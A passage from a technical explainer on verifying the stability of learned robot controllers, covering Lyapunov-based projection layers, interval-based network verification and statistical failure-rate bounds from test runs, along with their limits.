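Donti and colleagues also tested a system whose matrices could vary over time among mixtures of three known pairs. This is closer to an arm whose load can change within a given range. The projected network and the robust linear controller stayed stable, with costs of 16.1 and 43.3 under the adversary, while PPO and RARL again became unstable.

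The final layer can require a lot of computation. If the limit on the disturbance depends only on the state, a simple formula gives the closest permitted action, and training on the synthetic system took 115 minutes instead of 102. If the limit also depends on the action, the program must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and training took 1,158 minutes instead of 101.

The proof also requires a valid limit on the disturbance $w$. Cart-pole and the quadrotor are nonlinear, so $w$ has to cover the error of a linear approximation. Donti and colleagues fitted the limit to a grid of 50 points per variable, over a region based on 50 runs of an ordinary linear controller. They acknowledge that the fitted limit may be slightly inexact. A rigorous alternative would list the extreme cases of the linear approximation, but cart-pole, with four state variables and one action, could have up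 to $2^{25}$ (about 34 million). The proof also assumes that the controller acts continuously, whereas the simulated one acts at intervals of up to 0.05 seconds.

### Verifying a network without changing its actions

In principle, the same Lyapunov function can also provide a guarantee for a network as it is, without a final layer that changes its actions. An engineer has to show that the network's own action makes $V$ shrink in every state of some region, under every permitted disturbance. If $V$ can't grow at the region's edge, the system never leaves the region. For the arm, the check can cover all the loads by including the load as an extra variable between 1 and 3 kg.

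The network might fail between tested states, so the check has to divide the region into boxes and bound the network's action over each box, for example with the interval method of Everett and colleagues. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, but their number grows quickly. With ten intervals per variable, four state variables give 10,000 boxes, which take ten seconds at a millisecond each. The arm's twelve state variables give $10^{12}$ boxes, which would take 32 years even for a single load. Computing exact bounds for each box doesn't solve the problem, because it is NP-complete, as Everett and colleagues note.

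If the check succeeds, it proves stability regardless of how the network was trained. If it fails, the network may still be stable, because the boxes may be too large or another Lyapunov function might work. Donti and colleagues say they use their final layer because such global proofs are difficult for general nonlinear controllers. For a linear controller on linear dynamics, the earlier check with a single number $v$ needs no boxes, because one inequality covers every state.

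### Failure rates from test runs

When a proof is infeasible, an engineer can run the trained policy many times and calculate a statistical bound on its failure rate. Suppose the arm carries 300 loads, drawn independently at random from the expected range, without dropping any. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is about 0.05 when $p$ is 1%. The engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure. With one failure in 300 runs, the bound would be about 1.6%.

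The calculation uses only the outcomes of the runs, so it is the same for a network trained against an adversary, a network trained by domain randomisation and a hand-written controller. Because it requires no knowledge of the dynamics or the network, the method works for systems of any size.

But the bound applies only to the distribution from which the engineer drew the loads. Suppose the loads are spread evenly between 1 and 3 kg, and the arm drops every load in a band 2 grams wide. The band contains one load in a thousand, so 300 runs all miss it with probability $0.999^{300}$, or about 0.74. The failure rate is 0.1%, so the 1% bound holds. In the worst case, though, the arm fails every time, as it would in a factory whose parts all have the same weight within that band.

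With several uncertain parameters, the dangerous region can be a small share of all combinations without being narrow in any one parameter. For example, a region that covers a tenth of the range of each of three parameters makes up only a thousandth of all combinations.

As with test scores, the bound also no longer holds if the engineer uses the same runs to choose the policy. If 50 saved versions of a network each fail in 1% of runs and their results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a failure.

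Test runs can bound the worst case if the uncertainty set is a short list of fixed kernels and the engineer tests every one. Suppose the load can weigh only 1, 2 or 3 kg and returns lie between 0 and 100. With 300 runs at each load, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives 95% confidence that none of the three averages is more than 8.3 points too high. If the lowest average is 60, the robust value is at least 51.7 at that confidence level. For a continuous range of loads, no number of runs is enough without a proved limit on how quickly the return can change with the load. The same limit is needed to turn the lowest return on a grid of loads into a bound for the whole range.
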